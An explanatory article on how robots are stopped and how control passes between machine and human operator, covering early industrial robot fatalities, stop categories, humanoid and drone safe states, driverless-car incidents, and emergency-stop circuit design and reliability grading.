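# Stop and handover commands for robots: how control passes between machine and human operator

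## What it means to stop a robot or take control of it

A stop command makes a robot cease moving. A handover passes control of the robot from the machine to a person, or back again. Both are needed by people who supervise robots, including factory workers beside a welding arm, technicians who work with mobile or humanoid robots, operators who steer a machine from another building, and the drivers or remote staff who look after driverless vehicles. Stopping depends largely on hardware, while handover depends largely on human attention. The two often overlap in practice, since a person taking control often stops the machine first, and a machine whose request for help goes unanswered usually has to stop.

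### Two early deaths

On 4 July 1981 a robot killed Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts that Urada climbed over a safety fence to repair the robot. Unhooking the fence would have cut the power. He accidentally started the robot, and its arm crushed him. His colleagues were unfamiliar with the controls and didn't know that opening the fence would switch the robot off, so they could only watch until someone managed to power it down.

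Posch takes the detail about the colleagues from a UPI news report of December 1981, and the technical literature of the period is of limited help in checking it. Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982), in *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, a study from the Japanese Labour Ministry's institute for industrial safety, describe an accident much like Urada's without naming the man or the plant. A worker noticed a fault in a shaving machine (a metal-finishing tool) that ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two, made his adjustment by hand and switched the link back on. The robot had been idle behind him, and its arm shot out to full reach and pressed him against the machine. This account doesn't mention a fence. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, list four Japanese deaths,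 also without names. In one, a repairman climbed a safety fence and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine, which fits the news story. In another, a worker reactivated a robot before he was clear of it, which fits the institute's account better. Either or both could be Urada. Neither study mentions colleagues who could not find the switch. Labour inspectors did conclude that workers at Akashi were not familiar enough with the machines, so the story is believable, but it rests on press reports.

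The death of Robert Williams, two and a half years earlier, is better documented because it went to court. Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, the opinion of the Michigan Supreme Court, Levin (1989) attributes his death to a malfunctioning robotic machine, part of a system that Litton had designed and manufactured for Ford. According to Posch, a fault in the inventory system meant that Williams had to fetch parts by hand from the third level of a storage rack, where a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still active struck him from behind. Half an hour passed before anyone found his body. In an earlier ruling of the Michigan Court of Appeals, Judge Sullivan wrote that Williams went in to investigate a malfunction, and dated the death to 26 January 1979, while most accounts give the 25th.

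According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded $10 million, and Litton settled for less. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, claiming that Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out was on. A lock-out keeps a machine from starting while someone is inside. The court rejected Litton's claim on legal grounds and did not decide whether Ford had broken such a promise.

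The two men needed different kinds of protection. An emergency stop button would probably not have helped Williams, because nobody was standing near him, but a lock-out might have kept the vehicle still. At Akashi, colleagues were close by and there was a means of cutting the power, but they did not know how to use it.

Data from the 1980s give only limited support to the view, common among commentators of the time, that workers were to blame for robot accidents. In Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, from 1985, the International Labour Organization attributes most robot mishaps to human error and cites the death of a Japanese mechanic in 1981. Kawaguchi and colleagues, however, found that robot faults caused roughly half of 18 near misses, though this is a small sample. In Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, from 1987, a Labour Ministry official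 counts ten deaths in nine years and says that the robot moved unexpectedly in six of them. A designer therefore has to plan for both unexpected robot movement and people standing where they should not, quite possibly at the same moment.

### Who does what

The *designer*, usually the manufacturer, builds the robot and its stop functions. The *integrator* combines the robot with grippers, conveyors, fences and other machines into a working installation, and decides where the stop buttons go. The *operator* runs and supervises the installation. A *bystander* is anyone nearby who has no part in the task, such as a colleague at the next machine or a pedestrian on the pavement. A *remote operator* supervises the machine from elsewhere over a communication link, and may steer it (remote driving) or answer questions and give guidance while it continues to control its own movement (remote assistance).

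One company may fill several of these roles, and trouble often starts where one role ends and the next begins. Kawaguchi and colleagues pointed out that a manufacturer cannot make a robot safe alone, because every user puts it to work under different conditions. Sanderson and colleagues investigated a case that bears this out. A small American die-casting firm had bought a used robot, and its workplace included a steel "safety pole" to catch the arm if it moved erratically. In July 1984 the rear of the robot pinned an operator against that pole, and he died five days later. The safeguard had created the pinch point. (Sanderson and colleagues present this as the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, which does not square with the Williams verdict of 1983. Perhaps they did not count an automated storage system as a robot.)

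The same study compares this death with the four in Japan. All five victims were experienced and had gone in to fix something they saw as a problem, and in every case the robot struck the man from behind and trapped him against other equipment. Someone trapped like this may well be unable to reach a stop button, so the people around him, including bystanders, must be able to reach one and recognise it without training. Taking control of the robot is different, because an untrained person who moves the arm the wrong way can make things worse.

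### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The international standard for industrial robots, Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate clauses for three stopping functions.

An *emergency stop* is a stop that a person triggers by hand, with a single action, to avert or reduce an emerging hazard. It supplements other safeguards and does not replace them. Kawaguchi and colleagues consider it the last resort, needed even on a robot that monitors itself. The more advanced robots of 1982 had dozens of detectors that halted the machine on a fault, but detectors miss some faults, including faults in the detectors themselves, and then only a person can intervene. They mention a worker who was about to be trapped by a robot's positioner (the fixture that holds and turns the workpiece) when an emergency stop saved him.

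A safeguard triggers a *protective stop* automatically, for example when somebody walks through a light curtain, a scanner detects a leg, or the arm exceeds a safety limit on its speed. A *normal stop* ends ordinary work, such as when the operator finishes a batch, and does not require a hazard.

A robot can also stand still without having received any of these commands, and people have been hurt as a result. A robot waiting for a part looks the same as one that someone has switched off. Kawaguchi and colleagues identify two conditions in which a motionless robot does not count as safe: when it is waiting for a signal, and when it is holding a position under active control. In both, the robot remains in automatic mode and something other than a person can set it moving. In one of their cases, a worker saw a defective part on a conveyor and climbed up to remove it because the robot was motionless.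 The arm came down on his back, probably because he or the part had tripped a limit switch. People take this risk instead of pressing the emergency stop partly because one stop can halt an entire production line, and the researchers note that people are more reluctant to press it on larger lines.

The study also reports that manufacturers disagreed on what an emergency stop should do to the power supply. On older machines it cut the power. Some robots instead braked with their own motors, which stopped them quickly but required the power to stay on. A robot with live power can still move out of control. Standards now divide these options into stop category 0, which cuts the power at once, category 1, which cuts it after a controlled stop, and category 2, which leaves it on.

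### Handover and takeover

*Handover*, or handoff, is the process by which control passes between machine and human, in either direction. *Takeover* is the human's part when control passes from the machine, and consists of noticing that something needs attention, understanding it and acting. *Takeover time* runs from the request, or from the event that makes human control necessary, to the human's first effective control action.

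The die-casting accident of 1984 shows how taking control of a factory arm differs from stopping it. By the time a colleague found the victim, the arm had stalled but was still pressing on his chest, because the controller continued to drive it along its programmed path. A stop command could at best have removed the driving force. To get the arm off him, somebody had to take control of it and move it. His co-workers failed several times with the teach pendant, the hand-held unit for programming a robot and moving it manually. They then fetched a second pendant from another robot, and the director of manufacturing used it to free him.

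Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway, with a person behind the wheel, when roadworks close the lane ahead and the software cannot find a path. The car can stop by braking to a standstill, which requires nothing from the driver but may leave the car stationary in fast traffic. Alternatively, it can sound an alert and ask the driver to take over. The driver must then look up, see the cones, realise that the lane is ending, check the next lane and steer. If the driver does not respond, the car has to fall back on stopping, preferably somewhere better than the middle of the road. Engineers call the condition in which a robot is least likely to cause harm in a given situation its *safe state*, which is not always a standstill.

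Pressing a stop button takes one movement and very little knowledge, but taking control requires an up-to-date picture of what is going on, which human-factors researchers call *situation awareness*. The standard account, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things around one, such as the cones or the position of the arm. Level 2 is understanding what they mean together, for example that the lane is closed or that the arm is pressing on a man. Level 3 is anticipating what will happen next. Each level builds on the one below, so a driver who has not seen the cones cannot work out that the lane ends. Automation tends to weaken situation awareness. An operator who only watches a machine, perhaps for hours in which nothing goes wrong, loses track of what it is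 doing and is then *out of the loop*. As a result, the machine requests a takeover when the operator is least prepared for it.

Returning control to the machine has its own dangers. The worker at the shaving machine had control while he made his adjustment, and the arm struck when he switched the link back on, which returned control to the automatic system. In another of the Japanese cases, an operator pressed the start button without checking the cell, where a man was explaining the robot to two colleagues. ISO's robot standard has clauses on restart and reset, and on a single point of control, which means that only one control station at a time can set the robot in motion. Such measures help, but someone still has to check the cell before starting the robot.

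### Which rules apply to which machines

Japan introduced specific rules for industrial robots fairly quickly after the accidents. In *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a paper on these rules, Fujimori notes that the national safety ordinance of 1972 did not originally cover such robots and that a 1983 amendment added rules for them. Internationally, designers today have to deal with several overlapping documents.

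ISO 13850 sets out how an emergency stop function should work. It applies to almost all machinery, whatever its power source, except hand-held machines and machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines the stop categories. Neither standard is specific to robots, but a factory robot arm normally has to meet both.

ISO 10218 is the standard specifically for robots, but it covers only industrial use and excludes medical, service and consumer robots. Part 1 addresses manufacturers and covers the robot itself, while Part 2, as Posch explains, covers complete systems and their integration. Both parts have a 2025 edition. Whether the standard applies depends more on a robot's use than on its mechanism. It covers an arm that packs boxes in a warehouse but not the same arm serving drinks to the public. This matters to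 makers of humanoid robots who hope to sell one model to both factories and households.

These standards are technical agreements, and manufacturers follow them largely because that is the easiest way to show that a machine meets the law. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It covers much more than industrial robots, although road vehicles, including driverless cars, have their own approval rules. For autonomous mobile machinery, it provides for a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive information from the machine and stop it, start it or bring it to a safe position. This brings remote supervision into general machinery law, where earlier rules were mostly written for an operator standing next to the machine.

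### The order of the work

A designer first chooses the stop by deciding which condition is safest for the robot in each situation it may meet. The designer then builds the stop, from the button or safeguard through the controller to the brakes, so that the robot reaches that condition even when a part fails. Planning the handover comes next, once it is clear which situations a stop cannot resolve and who will have to deal with them. That plan determines what the operator needs to know about the robot's mode, surroundings and planned actions, and how early. Testing comes last and has to include people as well as hardware, because a test at Akashi that checked only whether opening the fence cut the power would presumably have passed.

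## Choosing what the robot does when it is told to stop

Before drawing any circuit, the designer has to decide what the motors, brakes and power supply do after a stop command. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 offers three options, stop categories 0, 1 and 2. They were written for machines that stay where they are when the power goes off. Two-legged robots and drones don't, so their designers have to work out the safe state first and then see which category, if any, achieves it.

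### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

In a *category 0* stop, the robot loses power immediately. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of factory arms, describes this as an uncontrolled stop in which every joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. The company uses it when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system develops a fault. In either case, relying on the controller to stop the arm would be unwise. But the arm may hit something beside its path, the jolt may throw a part out of the gripper, and anything that only the motors were holding up will fall unless a brake catches it.

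A *category 1* stop keeps the power on while the motors slow the arm along its programmed path, then cuts the power as soon as the arm stands still. The brakes then hold the joints. People nearby can predict where the arm will go, but it keeps moving for a moment, and the controller has to work until the arm has stopped. If the controller has failed, the arm may not slow down at all.

A *category 2* stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on. The motors hold the arm in position, and the safety-related control system checks that it does not move. Work can resume quickly, and the robot keeps its grip and posture. The risk is that a motionless machine with live motors can move again, as in the accidents that Kawaguchi and colleagues studied.

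An emergency stop is normally category 0 or 1 because the fault that made somebody press the button may lie in the controller that a category 2 stop depends on. Once the power is off, that controller can no longer drive the robot into anybody. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 (since replaced), lists only these two options and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. A manual from the motor manufacturer JVL repeats the matching clause of an older edition of IEC 60204-1, which also says that the emergency stop overrides every other function in every mode.

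Category 1 can be safer than category 0. A heavy cutting spindle that loses power may coast for a long time, when its motor could have braked it much faster. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* notes that computer-controlled cutting machines often use category 1, and advises designers to compare stopping times, the damage an abrupt stop would do and the risk to people under each option.

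As an exception, the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 allows the power to stay on after an emergency stop if that avoids additional hazards and the control system monitors the standstill, according to a survey of AI-driven robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) in *Physical AI*. In effect, this permits an emergency stop that ends like category 2. A designer who relies on the exception should be able to name the hazard that cutting the power would create, since a quicker restart would hardly justify leaving it on.

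### Loads, patients and aircraft

Gao and colleagues mention that removing power may release a load or destabilise the robot. The released load is often easier to deal with, because the designer can change the gripper. Suction cups fed by an electric pump eventually let go when the pump stops, but jaws closed by a spring hold without power, so a category 0 stop doesn't make them drop the part. They would also keep hold of a trapped hand, so the installation needs some way to open them manually.

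Stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is lifting a patient. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft proposal for overseeing autonomous robots after they enter service, uses the example of a transfer from bed to wheelchair. If the robot loses power halfway, the patient may fall. If its brakes lock, the patient hangs in the air, perhaps in pain or unable to breathe comfortably, until somebody finds a way to lower the lift. The patient is safe once their weight rests on the bed or the chair, and the robot usually has to keep moving to get them there. Whether the bed or the chair is nearer depends on how far the transfer has gone, so the designer needs to decide in advance when the robot should continue to the chair and when it should return to the bed.

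A drone with rotors falls if its power is cut. From 20 metres, it hits the ground at about 20 metres per second, or 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering, which fixed-wing aircraft cannot do, resembles a category 2 stop and works only as long as the battery lasts. A controlled descent followed by switching off the motors is closer to category 1, with a stopping phase that may take a minute. This is safe only over clear ground, so a drone above a crowd should first fly somewhere else, which means several more seconds of deliberate flight after the stop command.

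### Robots that need power to stay upright

Humanoid robots pose the same problem on the factory floor, next to people. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) calls it the *fail-passive gap*. Conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine is harmless once its power is cut, but a walking humanoid falls over. Its safe state is therefore a balanced standstill, which it can hold only while its motors, sensors and balance software keep working.

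The researchers built a small work cell around a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, and had it stop on command. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, depending partly on where the robot was in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stop. Braking harder isn't necessarily safer, because it can push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct.

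Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this halt to category 1. It looks more like category 2 under the definitions above, since the robot still draws power to stand after it has stopped. They leave the classification open until someone establishes whether and when the power goes off. They do not claim that the complete system could be certified, because nobody has established how often the balance software fails. Engineers can, by contrast, calculate a failure rate for the switches that cut the power in a conventional emergency stop.

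Two research groups have studied the positions from which a humanoid can stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict this for one task, in which a G1 takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it and puts it down. They recorded the robot's states during the task, replayed them in a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether the robot reached a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up and placing the object, rather than while it was walking. Its legs were usually still then, but its upper body hit the surroundings as it moved to the standing pose, so a stop that moves the arms to a standard position can itself cause an accident.

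The evidence doesn't support Sun and colleagues' suggestion that their monitor can meet SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety functions. They base it on the monitor recognising more than 99% of unsafe states at its strictest setting. But a SIL grade concerns how often the whole safety function fails dangerously, including through hardware faults, and accuracy on simulated examples doesn't establish that. At the same setting, the monitor correctly recognised only 62% of safe states, so it would have stopped the robot needlessly in more than a third of them. On the real robot, it recognised 94% of unsafe states over five test runs. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that such a method can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable argument.

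*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) added a second option for when the robot cannot stop upright. The software estimates whether an upright stop is still possible. If it is, a learned controller brings the robot to a stand. If not, the joints go into a damped mode and the robot sinks to the ground with some resistance. In simulation, the standing stop worked in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts, which started from poses and speeds taken from recordings of people. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 metres per second and became unreliable somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second.

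The estimate makes two kinds of mistake, and both matter to someone standing next to the robot. In a test of about 16,000 simulated stops, the software approved 31 of the 797 that ended in failure (3.9%). It also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked, sending the robot to the floor unnecessarily. With the movements taken from people, which were not in its training data, it approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

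The hardware results are harder to interpret. Long and colleagues triggered 150 stops on a real G1 during five different motions. Stops during the hardest motion failed 28 times out of 30. For the second-hardest, they report 1 failure in 30 and later a failure rate of 50%, which can't both be right. They also inferred the failures from the software's own estimates because they had not recorded the robot's pose. The experiment supports the idea that some motions leave no good way to stop, but it is weak evidence for any particular failure rate.

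No standard settles these matters yet. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply in industry. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels.

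In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft out for consultation, an early stage at which requirements can still change. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 names falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address, and says publication is targeted for about May 2028. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, gives a similar timetable in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. The standard will cover only the robot itself, and only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A later Part 2 will cover integrating such robots into an installation.

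### The minimal risk condition for vehicles

Driverless-vehicle engineers faced this problem earlier and call the safe state the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, the engineering association that publishes the widely used levels of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Eide and Holt point out that reaching it involves weighing both the risk of stopping and the risk of continuing.

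If a car's sensors fail, it may be unable to change lanes safely, and stopping in a live lane may then be the least bad choice. At SAE Level 4, where no driver has to be ready to take over, the vehicle must handle such a failure itself. Two collisions show how the right choice can change within seconds.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation three weeks after the accident. In a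 recall report filed that November, Cruise acknowledged that after some collisions its cars could try to pull over when they should have stayed put.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the other case. On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl ran into the road between two waiting cars near her school in Santa Monica, California. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. It stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The girl had walked to the side of the road and reported minor injuries.

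Pulling over is a good response to a flat tyre, but it was a terrible one when a woman was under the car. After a collision, the safe response is to stay exactly where the car stopped until somebody has established that nobody is under it or against it. Clearing the lane is a separate, later decision. The Santa Monica car followed that order, but nobody was beneath it, so the case doesn't show whether its sensors would have detected a person there. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause or said how the agent checked that the car could move.

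### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping can be sensible for one vehicle but cause problems when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

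Each car's decision to stop was defensible on its own, since a person would probably want a car that was unsure about a junction to stop and ask. But the cars all depended on the same group of people, and a single event made them all ask at the same time. A stationary car may also block a fire engine, which matters more during a blackout than on an ordinary day.

The designer of a fleet should therefore choose the stop behaviour based on how many vehicles might need help at once. If one car in a thousand needs help, waiting in the lane for a minute may be acceptable. If two hundred do, the cars need a fallback that doesn't require an operator's answer, such as continuing slowly through the junction under the four-way-stop rule or turning into a side street while they still can. Factories with many mobile robots on one wireless network have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a network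 fault can stop all the robots at once, and some may block fire exits.

### Taking away permission without stopping the robot

People may also want a robot to stop its task when nothing dangerous is happening, for example when a supervisor cancels the job or a software check shows that the robot no longer behaves as it did when it was approved. In *Physical AI Safety*, published in the trade magazine *Automation World*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that this differs from a fault or a hazard. A robot can be safely doing something it no longer has permission to do, and halting it midway can create a new risk. He recommends that companies define approved ways to exit each task in advance.

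Eide and Holt make the argument in more detail. In their view, withdrawing a robot's authority and stopping its body are separate actions, and treating them as one can cause the very harm that oversight should prevent. They propose the following order:

1. The robot switches to a fallback mode with restricted abilities, and loses its full authorisation.
2. It slows down and keeps only as much autonomy as it needs to reach a safe point.
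3. It completes the current action up to that point, for example by setting down the load or returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and tells that person its condition and the reason for the request.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a controlled stop of category 1 or 2.
6. If it breaches a hard safety limit, such as a limit on force, it may have to make an emergency stop of category 0 straight away, whatever it is doing.

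The paper states that this proposal has not been tested on real or simulated robots. It gives no time limits for the steps, since these depend on the task.

The distinction itself seems right to me of the patient halfway to the wheelchair, but the order has two weaknesses.

A patient in mid-air is better off if the robot finishes the movement before it gives up control, but steps 1 to 3 assume that the robot is still fit to finish it. If a supervisor has withdrawn permission because the software is behaving oddly, that software shouldn't lower the patient, so the fallback mode needs a simpler, separate controller. The last item also conflicts with the rest of the argument, because a category 0 stop after a collision would risk dropping a patient the robot is holding. Eide and Holt write only that such a stop "may" be required, so designers should not assume that it always is.

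### A humanoid with a 10 kg box

Suppose a humanoid 1.6 metres tall and weighing 60 kg walks at 1 metre per second past a worker who stands a metre to its side. It carries a 10 kg box at a height of one metre. The worker presses the emergency stop. (The figures are invented, and the calculations treat the robot as a simple rigid body.)

With category 0, the robot falls. The box drops too and hits the floor at about 4.4 metres per second, fast enough to break a foot. If the robot's joints lock and it topples rigidly, its head hits the floor at nearly 7 metres per second, and the worker is close enough to be hit. Category 0 would make sense only if the powered robot were more dangerous than the falling one, for instance because its arms were thrashing about.

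A Category 1 stop halts the robot and then cuts the power, so it still falls, just a second later. By then, the worker may have stepped closer to see what is wrong.

A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing with the box in its arms, but the robot has to brake gently. Stopping within one second moves the point where its feet must support it about 9 cm forward, and the box adds about 6 cm, which brings the point roughly to the tip of the foot. Stopping within 0.3 seconds would move that point about 36 cm forward, so the robot would have to take another step. Once it stands still, the worker is safe as long as the motors, battery and balance software keep working.

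A controlled crouch ends better. The robot bends its knees, sets the box on the floor, settles into a posture it can hold without power, and only then switches off. This amounts to a category 1 stop with a long stopping phase. But it takes several seconds and uses the space in front of the robot, where it could set the box down on someone's foot. Sun and colleagues also found the most failed stops in movements like bending and placing.

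The best choice is to combine the last two. The robot completes its step, stands still and keeps its arms where they are. If its sensors show that the floor in front is clear, it crouches, puts down the box and cuts its power. If the worker is in the way, it holds its position under the exception in IEC 60204-1 and signals that it needs room. If it starts to lose its balance, it goes into a damped fall, which does little to protect the worker because that mode does not steer the fall away from people. The installation should therefore keep people out of reach of a falling, loaded humanoid. Here that means a distance of well over 1.6 metres, and the worker in this example was already too close before anyone pressed the button.

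Nobody has yet shown that this sequence works with such a load. Ding and colleagues' robot carried a one-inch cube, and Long and colleagues' estimator excludes the arm joints by design. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the stopping trials with the box.

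## Building the path from the stop button to the brakes

A stop command needs a dependable route to the motors and brakes. In a factory arm this route is a chain of electrical contacts, and the robot can move only while current flows through all of them. Pressing the button interrupts the current. Most faults interrupt it too, so they stop the robot instead of disabling the button.

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, works through a typical circuit in which three emergency stop buttons share one safety module. Most industrial robots have some version of this circuit.

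### From the button to the brakes

The red button latches when pressed and stays down until someone twists or pulls it out. Without the latch, the stop command would end as soon as the person let go. The button has two *normally closed* contacts behind it, which carry current until a press forces them apart. A broken wire or loose terminal also stops the current, so it has the same effect as a press. If the contacts closed on a press instead, a broken wire would go unnoticed until someone needed the button.

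Contacts can also weld together when a surge of current melts their surfaces. Emergency stop buttons therefore have *direct opening* contacts, which the button pushes apart through a rigid link rather than a spring, with enough force to break a light weld.

The second contact protects against faults that keep the current flowing even when someone presses the button. If a crushed cable short-circuits one channel, pressing the button still opens the other and stops the robot. The safety module then detects that only one channel has opened and blocks a restart until someone has repaired the cable. It can also detect a short circuit between the channels, typically by sending a different test signal down each.

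Two contacts don't help if the mechanism between the button's red head and the contacts breaks, because both channels then stay closed and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. IDEC's *Order of actions and safety principles*, a guide from a Japanese switch maker, limits the number of operations in its example circuit and rules out mechanical faults on that basis. Hauke and colleagues assume that the factory has someone press each button at least once a year, which would reveal such a break.

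The module is a *safety relay* or, in larger installations, a programmable *safety controller*. According to the electrical manufacturer Eaton, a safety relay switches off its output paths when somebody operates the safety device or when a fault occurs. In the handbook's circuit, these outputs feed two contactor relays (electrically operated switches), either of which can cut off the motor. A coil holds each relay closed against a spring, so the relay opens when the coil loses current.

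If one of the two relays welds shut, the other still cuts off the motor. The machine would then depend on a single relay without anyone knowing, so each relay has an auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to its main contacts, that can't return to its rest position while a main contact is stuck. The module reads both auxiliary contacts before every start and blocks the start if either relay has failed to open. In the handbook's example, the machine starts only about twice a month, so a weld could go unnoticed for two weeks. If the other relay also welded shut in that time, the stop button would no longer cut off the motor.

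Another of the handbook's circuits has only one main contactor. If it fails to open, a monitoring device trips a circuit breaker further upstream. Tripping the breaker takes longer, so the designer has to add the delay to the stopping time.

Many robot drives now use *safe torque off* instead of disconnecting the motor. This function prevents the drive electronics from generating torque even though voltage is still present. A report on drive controls by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, lists it alongside *safe stop 1*, the drive's version of a category 1 stop. The safety system also has to respond if the controller fails to slow the arm. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* includes limits on stopping time and distance among the arm's safety functions. If the arm exceeds a limit, it stops under category 1 or 0.

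Once a stop removes motor torque, the joint brakes have to hold the arm up. Springs press the brakes on, and an electromagnet holds them off while the robot works, so a power cut applies them. The circuit can't detect worn brake linings, because the electrical signals are the same however well the brake grips. Locked brakes can also keep an arm pressed against somebody. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the European edition of Part 1 of the robot standard, has a clause on moving the robot without drive power, which rescuers may need to do to free the person.

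### Reset and restart

A person has to unlock and reset an emergency stop deliberately, and this action alone must not start a dangerous movement, according to a summary of the rule by the sensor maker Leuze. After someone pulls the button out, starting the robot takes a separate command. Suppose a technician is still in the cell when a colleague at the far end of the line pulls out the button, thinking that someone had knocked it by accident. The need for a separate command gives the colleague a second chance to check for people in the cell before the robot starts.

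A jammed start or reset button could defeat this. Many safety relays respond only when someone releases the reset button, so a taped-down button doesn't count as a command. The reset button belongs outside the cell, where the person pressing it can see the whole danger area and nobody inside can reach it.

Protective stops are less strict. Universal Robots allows an arm to resume automatically after a safeguard stop, its name for a protective stop that an external device triggers. This is reasonable when someone reaches through a light curtain and withdraws their hand. But if a person can walk through the curtain and stand behind it, the installation needs a manual reset, because the beam clears and the arm could restart while the person is next to it. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) includes waiting positions and unexpected start-up among the hazards that set robots apart from other machines.

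According to Universal Robots, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 didn't explicitly require a *restart interlock*, which keeps the robot still until someone gives a separate restart command. The 2025 edition requires the interlock and says it must be safety-rated, meaning that it has to meet its own reliability grade.

### Performance Level and Safety Integrity Level

Two grading systems express how reliable a safety function is. ISO 13849-1 uses a *Performance Level* (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses a *Safety Integrity Level* (SIL), which for machinery runs from 1 to 3. Both describe the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would keep the robot from stopping when it should. Failures that stop the robot needlessly don't count.

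Baudoin and Bello (2014), in *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function*, give the ranges for each Performance Level, and Hauke and colleagues match them to SIL:

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 1 |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 2 |
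| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | 3 |

PL d is the usual grade for robots. At the weaker end of its range, a stop function in continuous service fails dangerously about once in 114 years, and at the stronger end about once in 1,140 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots at the weaker end would have almost nine such failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause harm only if someone needs the stop before the fault is found.

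To choose the required level, the designer asks whether the injury would be permanent, how often and how long people are in the danger area, and whether they could still get out of the way. The designer then calculates what the circuit achieves. For a part that wears out, the calculation starts from its B10D value, the number of operations after which 10% of such parts have failed dangerously. With *n* operations a year, the mean time to dangerous failure in years is:

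MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × *n*)

The relays in the handbook's circuit have a B10D of 2 million and switch 36 times a year, for 12 emergency stops and 24 starts. That gives a mean time to dangerous failure of about 556,000 years. The handbook prints 55,556, apparently a slip, but both figures are far above the 100-year cap that the method sets for each of these channels. The performance level also depends on the circuit's structure and on the share of dangerous faults that the module detects, here 90%, so a designer can't reach a high level with good components alone.

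The pair of relays and the button each contribute 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and the module adds 0.2 × 10⁻⁸. The total of 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ is just inside PL e, one level better than the example required. Because the failure rates add together, a long chain can drop a level even if every part is good. Baudoin and Bello note that more than three PL e parts in series count only as PL d, and that a single PL a part reduces the whole chain to PL a.

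Two channels add little protection if a single event, such as overheating or a voltage surge, can disable both. Under ISO 13849-1, countermeasures such as separate cable routes and overvoltage protection earn points, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 out of 100.

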